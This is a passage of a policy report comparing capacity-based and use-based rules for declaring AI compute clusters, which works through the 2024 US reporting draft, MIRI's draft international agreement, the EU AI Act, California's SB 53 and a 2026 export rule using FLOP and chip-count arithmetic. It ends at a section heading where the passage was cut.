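# Capability-based and use-based declaration rules for AI compute clusters

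## What a declaration rule for computing clusters has to decide

A declaration rule for AI compute sets out which computing clusters a state or company must report, either to a national regulator or to the other parties to an international agreement. Proposals to limit AI development rely on such rules because hardware is easier to monitor than data and algorithms, which developers can easily copy. The chips for a large model fill buildings, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that outsiders can measure what those chips can do and that only a few companies have enough of them.

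Suppose several states have agreed to limit the training of advanced AI models. One of them has told the others that its cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common AI processor, is a civilian machine for weather forecasting. Months later, inspectors find that the chips have run near full load for weeks and that the traffic between them does not look like forecasting, both signs of AI training. The host government answers that the weather service moved to newer equipment in the spring, and that the health ministry now uses the old cluster to adapt a small language model for hospitals.

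Whether that answer matters depends on the rule in force. If every owner of 10,000 such chips has to declare them, the repurposing does not affect that duty, and the inspectors can go straight to asking whether the training was allowed. If the duty falls only on clusters that train large models, the answer determines whether it applies. The inspectors then have to establish when the work changed, how big the new job was and whether the ministry should have filed a report before starting it. A different agreement might let them ask for the ministry's records and treat any computing the ministry could not account for as training.

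### Clusters, workloads and the arithmetic between them

A cluster is a group of machines networked closely enough to work on one job. The job it runs at a given time is its workload, which an operator can often change by loading different software.

Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs. The machines run examples through the model, measure the error, adjust the parameters slightly and repeat. The chips have to share their adjustments as they go, so large training runs generally need fast networking. Inference runs a finished model to produce outputs, such as a reply to a user's question. The parameters stay fixed, and a small group of chips can usually handle each request. Traditional scientific computing involves no AI model. A weather simulation, for example, steps physical equations forward in time, often using more precise numbers than AI work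 needs.

These categories overlap. Weather centers now train their own AI forecasting models. Reinforcement learning, a common stage of training, involves a good deal of inference because the model produces large volumes of output and then learns from the results.

Capacity and use are measured in different units with similar names. FLOP/s is the rate at which hardware can perform arithmetic operations, and FLOP is the total number of operations a job uses. Even specialists blur the notation. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), for example, gives two American thresholds in "FLOPs", although one is a total for a training job and the other is a rate for a data center. A cluster's installed capacity is the most computing its chips could do per second, whether or not they are running. One H100 chip can perform 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, and this rate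 is used as a unit of capacity called the H100-equivalent.

A short formula connects the two quantities:

total FLOP = chips × peak rate per chip × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of the peak rate that a job achieves, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. The disputed weather cluster has 10,000 chips at 989 trillion FLOP/s each, which gives an installed capacity of about 9.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At an assumed utilization of 40 percent, it would perform roughly 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* cites 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP for the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which the disputed cluster could match in about 22 hours.

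An inspector can work out installed capacity by counting the chips and looking up their peak rate. The hardware alone does not show how heavily the cluster was used or how long each job took. The chip count does set an upper limit, because even at full utilization the cluster could not have performed more than 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP at 16-bit precision in those 90 days. That limit is the same whether the machines forecast storms, answered patients' questions or trained a model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists both the amount of compute and its division between training and inference among the things that outsiders could verify now or in the near future, but a chip count helps only with the amount.

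### Trigger, content and prohibition

Arguments about declaration rules often conflate three separate choices. The trigger is the fact that creates the duty to declare. The content is the information the declaration must include. The prohibition, if there is one, is the conduct the agreement rules out. Negotiators can base each of these on capacity or use, and their choice for one does not settle the others.

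An agreement could, for example, require owners of clusters above a certain size to declare only each cluster's location and number of chips, and forbid training runs above a certain total of FLOP. The declaration's trigger and content would then depend on capacity, while the prohibition would depend on use. A weather service with a very large machine would have to declare it, even though the agreement restricts only training, but could continue forecasting as before. Confusing the trigger with the prohibition could lead people to think that the agreement forbids forecasting, or that only training clusters must be declared.

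In this report, a capability-based rule is one with a capacity trigger, and a use-based rule is one whose trigger is what the compute does or whom it serves. A capability-based rule may still require a purpose claim, which is the operator's statement of what a cluster is or was for. In the weather case, the government would then have had to send the other parties a correction when the health ministry took over. If it failed to, the inspectors could fault it for an outdated entry but could not accuse it of hiding a cluster.

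A declaration rule can require information far removed from the concerns of AI safety. In a bill now before the US Congress, Reps. Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer propose that the operator of any AI data center larger than 50 megawatts report the center's environmental footprint to the Environmental Protection Agency each year (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026). The requirement depends mainly on size, measured in electrical power, but also partly on use, because it covers only AI data centers.

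Whoever drafts a capacity trigger must also choose what to measure and where to set the threshold. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) observes that every cluster-reporting threshold enacted or proposed so far measures only computing rate, and it recommends also measuring memory. The thresholds it compares differ widely. A 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues would require registration above 16 H100-equivalents, while the American threshold works out to about 100,000.

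### The reporting rule that the United States proposed in 2024

That American figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order directed the Department of Commerce to collect reports from developers of the most capable AI models and from owners of very large clusters. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a draft regulation in the Federal Register (2024) that included both a use trigger and a capacity trigger.

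Under the draft, a company or person would have had to notify BIS each quarter of either of two activities, under way or planned for the next six months:

- conducting an AI training run of more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for AI training, its machines connected by networking faster than 300 gigabits per second.

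The duty covered US citizens and permanent residents, anyone in the United States, and US organizations, including their foreign branches. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

The two triggers would have caught different owners. A company with 110,000 H100s on a fast network would have had to report them even if it used them only for weather simulation. The owner of the 10,000-chip cluster in the dispute would have stayed at about a tenth of the capacity threshold. At 40 percent utilization that owner would have needed some 293 days of continuous training to pass 10^26 operations, so a 90-day run would have met neither test. Repurposing would not have changed this. The draft attached the cluster duty to acquiring or building a cluster, and a new workload on machines already in place would have required a notice only if it was itself a training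 run above the limit. (The explanatory text that accompanies the draft also speaks of those who "possess" clusters, so BIS may have meant the duty to reach further.)

Which clusters had to be declared depended heavily on definitions. The draft specified capacity "without sparsity", which excludes the doubled speed that chipmakers quote for calculations in which many of the numbers are zero. Morrison Foerster had used the doubled speed when it translated the order's threshold into about 50,000 H100s, half the number that the draft's convention gives. BIS also changed the definition of a cluster. The executive order had counted machines in a single data center with connections above 100 gigabits per second. The draft raised the required network speed and dropped the single-site requirement.

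The use trigger also had a definitional problem. BIS defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and explicitly included fine-tuning, the later adjustment of a model that already works. The health ministry's project, though small, is training under that definition. But the draft counted operations per training run, whereas the order had counted them per model, and the draft had no method for adding up successive runs on the same model. A developer that trained in stages could have argued that no single stage passed 10^26 operations.

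A notice was only the start of the procedure. BIS would then have sent questions, and the respondent would have had 30 days to answer them and seven days for any clarification. The questions had to cover four topics:

- training activities, current and planned, and the security around them;
- ownership and protection of the model's weights, which are its parameters;
- the results of red-teaming, meaning structured attempts to find a system's flaws;
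- other matters of safety, reliability or national security risk.

Both triggers led to this one list. The executive order had called for cluster owners to report the existence, location and total computing power of their clusters, but none of those items is among the four topics, although BIS could still ask about anything else. The owner of a very large weather-forecasting cluster would therefore have had to report because of its hardware, but the listed questions would have been about AI models. BIS noted in the explanatory text that the order's model-related duties applied to cluster owners only to the extent that they developed such models, so that owner would presumably have left most answers blank. The draft also prohibited nothing, so a company could train a model of any size as long as it reported the run.

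BIS expected to revise the thresholds over time, and a fixed use trigger covers more training runs as they grow. In September 2024 the bureau judged that 10^26 operations exceeded the training compute of all or virtually all models in use. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put the number of publicly available models above that threshold at two in April 2025, and forecast 81 by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent range of 45 to 148.

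The companies most affected did not object to reporting in principle. Bullock (2024) reviewed their public comments in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*. Anthropic wanted to report twice a year instead of quarterly and to have more time to answer questions, and OpenAI wanted limits on what BIS could collect and how it could use the answers. Bullock thought a court challenge was unlikely and expected the reporting requirements to last unless the next administration scrapped them.

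On January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Another order three days later required officials to immediately review all regulations and other actions that agencies had taken under the revoked order (Federal Register, 2025). Commerce's draft reporting rule was still a proposal in November 2024, the date of the copy used for its entry in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). Commerce appears not to have finalized or formally withdrawn it since. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* reports that an executive order of June 2, 2026 expressly rejects mandatory licensing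 or preclearance.

### Three positions

BIS could combine the two triggers with little risk because it was dealing with a handful of companies under its own jurisdiction, and because its draft restricted no training, so a company had little to gain by misdescribing its work. The risk is greater for states that have agreed to restrict training, since a false account of a cluster's use may conceal training they have banned. These states have three broad options.

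On the capability-based view, an owner must declare a cluster once its installed capacity passes a threshold, whatever the workload.

On the use-based view, whether a cluster must be declared should depend only on what it is used for or whom it serves, so that ordinary civilian computing stays outside the system.

The remaining view is that undocumented compute should count as training until the operator produces enough evidence that it was not used for training. Compute is undocumented if it was available in a given period and the operator has shown no verifiable use for it.

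## The case for declaring installed capacity whatever it runs

Supporters of a capability-based rule point first to what an inspector can establish in a single visit. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes inspectors who go to a data center, count the chips, check them for tampering and set up cameras. States could begin such visits almost immediately with current technology. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, which it expects would most likely kill everyone on Earth. Its staff have done much of the detailed work on capacity rules, including some of the sharpest criticism of them.

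Inspectors can check their count against other evidence without knowing what the machines were computing. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a few factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips. States that monitored those factories would therefore know roughly how many new chips each country had received. Chips sold before the agreement are harder to trace, and smuggled ones may not appear in any records. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed et al., 2024) proposes electricity as a further check. Investigators could use the power a site receives to estimate how much computing it does and whether it is larger than the agreement allows, although they might detect only large violations this way.

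Workloads are much harder to establish. Most chips that run AI models can also train them, so a state that bans large training runs has to deal with owners who insist that they only do inference. A true declaration of use can also quickly become false. At 40 percent utilization, the 10,000 H100s in the disputed weather cluster would need about 70 hours to perform 10^24 FLOP, the most that MIRI's draft agreement allows for a training run. The government could have declared the cluster's use accurately on Monday, switched it to training on Tuesday morning and passed the limit on Friday. Installed capacity changes more slowly, because somebody has to deliver, power and cool the chips.

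A capacity trigger also makes it simpler to accuse a party of a violation. An undeclared cluster above the threshold is a violation even if its owner used it only to forecast the weather. The parties may still disagree about the number of chips, but a second team can recount them. Inspectors do not have to show that a government lied about its intentions, which is much harder to prove and to say in public.

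This advantage applies only to the duty to declare. Once a cluster is on the register, the parties still have to find out whether anyone has used it for forbidden training, which means assessing claims about its purpose. But by then the inspectors know where the machines are and how much computing they could have done.

### What the MIRI draft agreement requires

The fullest example of such a rule is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would run the system, with a technical body to keep the register and coordinate inspections. Each state would have to declare every "covered chip cluster" in its jurisdiction. In the current text, this means any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s or more than their combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building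 would exceed the limit, as would any supercomputer.

Chips belong to the same cluster if they meet any of these tests:

- they are physically in the same place;
- the connections between their machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second;
- they are networked to perform workloads together.

The location test also covers idle hardware, so 17 H100s in crates in one warehouse would seem to count. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the drafters chose 25 gigabits per second because AI hardware normally uses faster links and almost no home or office internet connection is that fast.

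The workload test, by contrast, makes the trigger depend partly on use. Two distant sets of ten chips linked by an ordinary internet connection form one cluster only if they work on the same job. An inspector who finds ten chips cannot tell by counting them whether they share a job with another set.

The draft defines an "AI chip" as a chip designed primarily for AI, or other hardware that an owner could effectively repurpose, so this term also does not limit declaration to chips designed for that purpose. The drafters' commentary says that no clear line separates AI chips from others, and that a set above the threshold is covered if its owner could configure it to train or run AI. A government therefore could not keep such a cluster off the register by describing it as a weather computer.

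States would have 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to find their covered clusters, bring them into declared facilities and submit the register. For each cluster, the register would give the location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. States would have to update it at least every 90 days. They would also have to announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval. The register would not list workloads, which inspectors would learn about through continuous monitoring at the declared sites. Any chips they could not monitor well enough would have to be powered off.

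Broken, surplus and retired chips count as working until the technical body has certified their destruction. Otherwise, a state could write off chips on paper and keep them for undeclared work. Under this rule, the move to newer equipment in the weather dispute would not have been a reason for the government to take the old cluster off its register.

The drafters also consider staggered deadlines. States might declare clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents within the first 10 days, those above 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones later. This would give inspectors time to build up their inspection capacity, but also give states more time to hide small clusters.

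### How long an undeclared cluster would need

Whoever sets a capacity threshold also determines how long an undeclared cluster would need to complete a forbidden training run:

time = training limit ÷ (installed capacity × utilization)

The MIRI draft forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP and places those above 10^22 under monitoring. Its drafters assume that someone with 16 H100s would train at 8-bit precision, where each chip performs about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second, twice its 16-bit rate. They also assume 50 percent utilization, which they call realistic but optimistic. The 16 chips then deliver

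16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

and reach 10^22 FLOP in about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. The forbidden level of 10^24 takes 100 times as long, or two years. A small company could therefore do a monitored-size run on undeclared chips within a week or so, but would have to keep going for two years to exceed the limit. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calls a run of that length unprecedented and suggests that others might detect it.

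One reason nobody trains a model for two years is that a rival who starts later, with better chips and methods, would finish first. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* estimates that the longest worthwhile run lasts about four and a half months at current rates of progress. In that time 16 H100s would get less than a fifth of the way to 10^24 FLOP. But an agreement that succeeded in slowing progress sharply would make a two-year run more attractive. The paper's estimate then rises to 740 days, slightly more than the 16 chips need to reach 10^24 FLOP.

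The American threshold of 10^20 operations per second leaves a much smaller margin. At 40 percent utilization, a cluster of that size performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second. It would take about 29 days to reach 10^26 operations, the total at which a training run became reportable. A cluster a tenth that size could reach the same total within a year without its owner having to declare it, so the rule also needed the separate trigger for training runs.

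It was also unclear how many chips the American threshold meant. The text of the executive order, as govinfo publishes it, gives a number of operations per second without the precision at which to measure them. Data Center Dynamics pointed this out in the week the order came out and thought 16-bit the most likely reading. The order also left open whether to use the doubled speeds for calculations with sparsity. The possible readings differ by a factor of four:

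| How the owner measures speed | Trillion operations per second, one H100 | H100s needed to reach 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, without sparsity | 989 | about 101,000 |
| 16-bit, with sparsity | 1,979 | about 51,000 |
| 8-bit, without sparsity | 1,979 | about 51,000 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3,958 | about 25,000 |

The Commerce Department's draft ruled out the doubled speeds but still did not specify a precision. The owner of 70,000 H100s could have measured at 16 bits and declared nothing, while an official who measured at 8 bits would have expected a report. The department did settle how to count what chips spend most of their time doing, which is multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third. A note in the copy held by ETO AGORA counts this as two operations. An owner who counted it as one would have halved the cluster's apparent capacity.

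The MIRI draft avoids the problem by stating its threshold both at 16 bits and in total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure. TPP multiplies operations per second by the bit length of the numbers, so an H100 scores about 15,800 at either 16 or 8 bits. A rule based on counting chips needs a clearly defined unit, because any ambiguity would again give the owner grounds for dispute.

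### Whether capacity still limits what an owner can train

All of these calculations assume that a small cluster can train only a weak model. Barnett, who works at MIRI, splits this assumption into two conditions. Training advanced models must require large, monitored clusters, and the models that developers can train below the limit must remain harmless.

Frontier training has so far used very large clusters. Meta trained Llama 3.1, its largest model of 2024, on 16,384 H100s. By 2025 the largest data centers held more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to the commentary on the MIRI draft. Barnett, writing in August 2026, says a frontier model requires 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but these are round figures, and measured sizes for 2026 clusters are hard to find. Cluster size can also be estimated from training compute. By around the end of 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI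 computing, had put the largest runs at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilization, a run of that size would need about 160,000 H100s for 90 days.

#### Training spread over several sites

AI companies have begun training single models across several data centers, partly because one site may not have enough electricity. Lockwood, in *multicluster training*, sees Nvidia's proposed change to its communication software as a strong sign that the technique is reaching mainstream use. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* cites a 2025 feasibility study that sketched a network of 23 large data centers, joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber and drawing 10 gigawatts.

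The MIRI rule easily covers a network like this, since each site has far more than 16 chips. But the executive order defined a cluster as a single site, so an owner with 40,000 H100s at each of three linked sites (120,000 in total) would have had nothing to declare if capacity was measured at 16-bit precision. The Commerce draft would have counted the three sites as one cluster if the links between them were fast enough.

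The harder case is training spread over many sites that are each too small to declare. Ordinary internet connections are too slow for conventional training, but in low-communication training each site works on its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their results. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research by Kryś and colleagues which found that startups had already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents in this way. The largest published run using the main family of such methods is now Covenant-72B, a 2026 model with 72.7 billion parameters that took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is 48 times the MIRI draft's threshold for monitoring training, about half its threshold for prohibiting it, and roughly a thousandth of the compute used in the largest conventional run.

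*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* simulates much larger runs and concludes that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed training limit with hardware below every proposed registration threshold, though at a higher cost than in a single cluster. Its author, Robi Rahman, also works at MIRI, so the finding counts against his own organization's proposal. The result is firmer for the lower limits than for the higher ones, because the experiments behind the simulation used models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies, and the largest simulated runs go far beyond both. The paper reports substantial uncertainty above 10^26 FLOP.

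Low-communication training was already illegal under the first version of the MIRI draft, because chips that are networked to perform workloads together count as one cluster. But MIRI acknowledges that the owner of a small set of chips could deny taking part. Inspectors would then have to dispute what the chips were used for, which a capacity trigger was meant to avoid.

MIRI responded in April 2026 by adding the memory limit to the definition. A site has to hold a model in memory to train it, and some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed. Under the original text, a chip with an H100's memory and a third of its speed counted as a third of an H100, so an owner could keep almost 50 of them in one place without declaring them. Now each counts in full toward the memory limit. MIRI calculates that, with this change, secretly training a frontier-scale model on undeclared chips costs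 nearly twice as much and takes five times as many sites.

The draft also bars states from breaking up clusters to get below the threshold, or rotating small sets of chips among sites to defeat monitoring. They must make reasonable efforts to watch for sales that could add up to a new cluster. Spreading a run over many sites wastes computing power, so the developer would need more chips in total, and a good register would show that those chips were missing. Technicians would have to visit every site, and any technician could inform the authorities. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such an operation would stay secret, but that judgment depends on states having located nearly all existing chips at the start, which is probably the hardest step in the plan.

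Mueller, whom *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats as the strongest skeptic in the literature, argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control over the world's computing infrastructure. The paper itself warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. Mueller's objection seems too strong at present, because most AI computing power sits in a fairly small number of large data centers. It would become more convincing if a few dozen ordinary chips were enough to train a dangerous model.

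#### Better algorithms and cheaper chips

Algorithms will mainly determine whether a few dozen chips could become enough. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Barnett reports estimates that the computing needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A capacity threshold would have to fall at the same rate to give the same protection. A threshold of 16 H100s would fall to a single chip after two and a half years at the slowest of these rates, and in about eight months at the fastest.

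Averages also hide sudden jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven on its own. Regulators might have little warning of another such change.

The threshold is measured in H100-equivalents, a unit of speed, so faster chips do not in themselves weaken it. But as hardware gets cheaper, more people come within the threshold. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, and few individuals own that many. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, the computing power that a dollar buys grows by 37 percent a year. If that continues, the same capacity will cost roughly $100,000 in 2030, and many more laboratories, small firms and hobbyists will own enough to have to declare it. This favors raising the threshold, despite the case for lowering it as algorithms improve.

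MIRI's main answer is that thresholds can change. The draft asks the technical body to review the definition of a cluster and mentions 8 H100-equivalents as a possible lower limit. Revision can keep up with slow progress, but a threshold of 16 chips cannot be lowered very far. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify. MIRI's simulation assumes that algorithms would improve by 50 percent a year under such restrictions. At that rate, the threshold would take nearly seven years to fall from 16 chips to one.

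Barnett believes that governments would need some restrictions of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months. This is a significant concession, because a capacity rule is attractive mainly for being easy to verify by counting, and over several years it would depend on a research ban, which nobody can verify that way. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers regularly, since they are still fairly few, and warns that the restrictions would become far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

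#### Work on models that already exist

The two-year figure for 16 chips applies to training a model from scratch. Developers can also improve a finished model through post-training, which usually takes less computing, and many capable models are free to download. The MIRI draft sets a lower limit for post-training than for training from scratch, at 10^23 FLOP. Under the draft's assumptions, sixteen H100s would reach that limit in 73 days, so the 16-chip threshold gives much weaker protection against post-training. MIRI admits that how much capability a given amount of post-training adds is uncertain.

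Running a model takes even less hardware. According to Barnett, a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. The largest open models take up about 1,000 gigabytes, which fits within the 1,280 gigabytes an owner may hold without declaring anything. The draft allows people to go on using existing models on the grounds that they are not dangerous. If someone did train a dangerous model, a register of clusters above 16 chips would not show who was running it. Models that become more capable when they run for longer are a partial exception. If they need a great deal of computing to become dangerous, they may be able to do so only on clusters that states already monitor.

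Some critics reject computing power as a measure altogether. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper by a company that develops language models, argues that factors other than compute affect what a model can do, and that factors other than capability affect how risky it is. This criticism is stronger against a limit on training than against a duty to declare. If a large declared cluster turns out to be harmless, its owner has faced some unnecessary paperwork and inspections. Missing a small cluster that matters is a more serious error, and better algorithms and post-training both make it more likely.

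### The dispute over 16 chips

People have criticized the number 16 as both too high and too low. In an online discussion of the draft, one reader argued that it was much too low. At 50 percent utilization, 16 H100s would need 1,981 years to match the largest existing training runs, none of which has caused a catastrophe. Allowing for algorithms ten times better than today's, the reader concluded that with a threshold of about 64 H100s, training a frontier model would still take 50 years. According to another comment, such a small cluster would also have too little memory for frontier training.

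A reply on MIRI's behalf attributed most of the difference to the training limit. The reader had used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, while the draft forbids training above 10^24. At 8-bit precision, 64 H100s would reach the draft's limit in only about six months. The allowance for better algorithms also looks small, since developers would use it up in roughly two years if algorithms improved threefold each year. The reader's calculation holds only if research restrictions succeed for decades, or if the world is willing to let models reach today's frontier but go no further.

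The opposite criticism is that inspectors cannot find clusters this small. MIRI concedes that a limit of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable." The online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which includes a version of the draft, roughly ranks clusters of different sizes by how hard they are to locate. The table shows that ranking alongside the time each cluster would need to reach 10^24 FLOP at 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilization.

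| Size of cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | How hard it is to find, in MIRI's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 2 years | probably not reliably possible |
| 100 H100s | 117 days | may become quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | unclear |
| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 H100s | 3 hours | easy |

Intelligence agencies could probably enforce a threshold of 10,000 H100s with their existing methods, but an undeclared cluster just below it could complete a forbidden run in little more than a day. MIRI chose a lower threshold, which makes undeclared clusters harder to detect but means a forbidden run on one would take much longer. To find these smaller clusters, it relies on domestic authorities with access to sales records, interviews with the technicians who build data centers, and police investigations where someone appears to be hiding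 chips.

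## The case for declaring only the uses that matter

A register of clusters shows who owns the chips, but often someone else is using them. Cloud providers rent out AI chips by the hour, so a company can train a large model without owning any. If it rents 10,000 H100s in a registered data center, the register correctly lists their location and serial numbers under the provider's name, but nobody has to declare the customer or the model. A use-based rule would instead tie the declaration requirement to the training run or the customer.

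American export law long had a similar gap. BIS advised in January 2009 that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to export controls, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The advice mattered much more once BIS began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A Chinese company that could not import such a chip without a license could still rent one in a third country.

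A use-based rule would also affect far fewer people. Under the MIRI draft, the owner of 17 H100s would have to declare them even if they only sort medical scans. Very large training runs are much rarer, and BIS estimated in 2024 that at most 15 companies exceeded its reporting thresholds. Developers at that scale plan their runs months ahead and know roughly how much computing they will use. Their declarations would also be more informative than a list of serial numbers, because an official who learns that a company is about to train a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP knows what to ask next.

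A limit on total training compute also covers work that a capacity threshold misses. A developer who spreads a run of 10^25 FLOP over 500 small sites may have no cluster large enough to register, but has still carried out a run of 10^25 FLOP and owes a report. (Better algorithms weaken both kinds of threshold.)

Governments already regulate other activities this way. American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, but not the size of their vaults. The bank files the report, so the authorities do not depend on customers to report themselves. Current AI rules more often set a similar threshold than require a report from someone other than the compute user.

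### Triggers based on the size of a training run

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the best-known trigger of this kind. It applies to general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. If training such a model took more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and classes it as posing systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition or the provider learns that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

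The provider can contest the classification by arguing in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. The Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the same class on other grounds, such as its number of users. The 10^25 figure therefore creates a rebuttable presumption about what the model can do, which stands until the provider produces enough evidence against it. Applying the presumption requires knowing how much computing the training used, and that figure normally comes from the provider.

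California's threshold is ten times higher. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations but does not require them to register clusters. A developer is covered once it has started training a model and intends to use that much computing. It must publish a report with each new model of this size and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

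The MIRI draft has a use trigger as well as a register of clusters. Article IV sets training limits of 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Between the two, developers need the coalition's approval and must be monitored, and below the lower limit they need neither. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, defend these low limits because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model and a limit set too high could be disastrous. They note that several recent models are only slightly above the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Developers could keep running both models but could not train new ones at that scale.

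The table shows how long the 10,000 H100s in the weather dispute would take to reach each threshold at 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilization.

| Training compute | Where the threshold comes from | Time on 10,000 H100s | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI draft, Article IV | 42 minutes | approval and monitoring |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI draft, Article IV | 70 hours | prohibition |
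| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | 29 days | notice to the Commission, safety duties |
| 10^26 operations | California's SB 53 | 293 days | published reports, incident reporting |

A 90-day training run on that cluster, at about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, would exceed the European threshold but not the Californian one. The European duty to notify the Commission covers only general-purpose models, so it would not apply to a model that only forecasts the weather, however much computing its training took. The health ministry's language model might well be general-purpose, but adapting a small model would use only a tiny part of the cluster's 90-day capacity.

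The plan from Scher and colleagues does not rely on developers to report these runs honestly. Monitoring starts by establishing whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones, and inspectors at first have continuous physical access to the hardware. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will later allow finer distinctions, which would permit more safe uses with fewer inspections. Article IV depends on the register because inspectors can watch only the chips they know about.

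### The November 2026 rule and the customer served

The size of a training run does not show who will control the resulting model. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 (15 CFR 744.24) applies according to who the customer is instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as a way to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments.

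Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the fullest public explanation of the rule. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips, anywhere in the world, needs a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide "significant compute" to a company headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, or to one whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Group D:5 is made up of the countries under a US arms embargo and has more than 20 members, including China.

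This is a licensing requirement, which is stricter than a duty to declare because the government must consent before the transaction goes ahead. But its trigger is use-based. Under this provision, a Norwegian data center can buy 5,000 H100s without a license if it will use them to serve Norwegian hospitals, but it needs a license if it will rent the same chips to a Chinese software company.

#### A use defined by a capacity figure

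"Significant" would be too vague to enforce on its own, so BIS gave it a number. Compute becomes significant above 12,000,000 TPP in total. One H100 scores 15,824, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100-equivalents

and the 759th chip crosses it. BIS could not define the use it wanted to control without also saying how much hardware had to serve it.

The limit applies only to the capacity that serves the listed companies. The 10,000-chip weather cluster scores about 158 million TPP, 13 times the threshold, but its operator would stay below the limit by renting no more than 7.5 percent of the chips to Chinese companies. An inspector needs the operator's records to check that share. Counting chips on site is not enough, because software assigns them to customers and can reassign them within seconds.

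Because the rule covers only certain customers, BIS could set the threshold as low as 759 H100s. The 2023 executive order's threshold for reporting a cluster worked out to about 101,000 H100s, more than 130 times as many. If every owner of 759 H100s had needed a license, a great many universities and ordinary businesses would have had to apply. Most of them have no Chinese customer renting hundreds of chips, so they can largely ignore the new rule once they have checked who their customers are. This is probably the best practical argument for use-based triggers.

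The figure is still high enough to allow substantial training. At 40 percent utilization, 758 H100s reach the MIRI draft's prohibited level of 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days and perform 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, just below the European threshold. TPP is also a rate, so it does not depend on how long a customer keeps the chips. Read literally, the threshold covers a company that rents 1,000 H100s for four hours but not one that rents 750 for a year, although the second could do more than 1,600 times as much computing.

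#### Linked data centers

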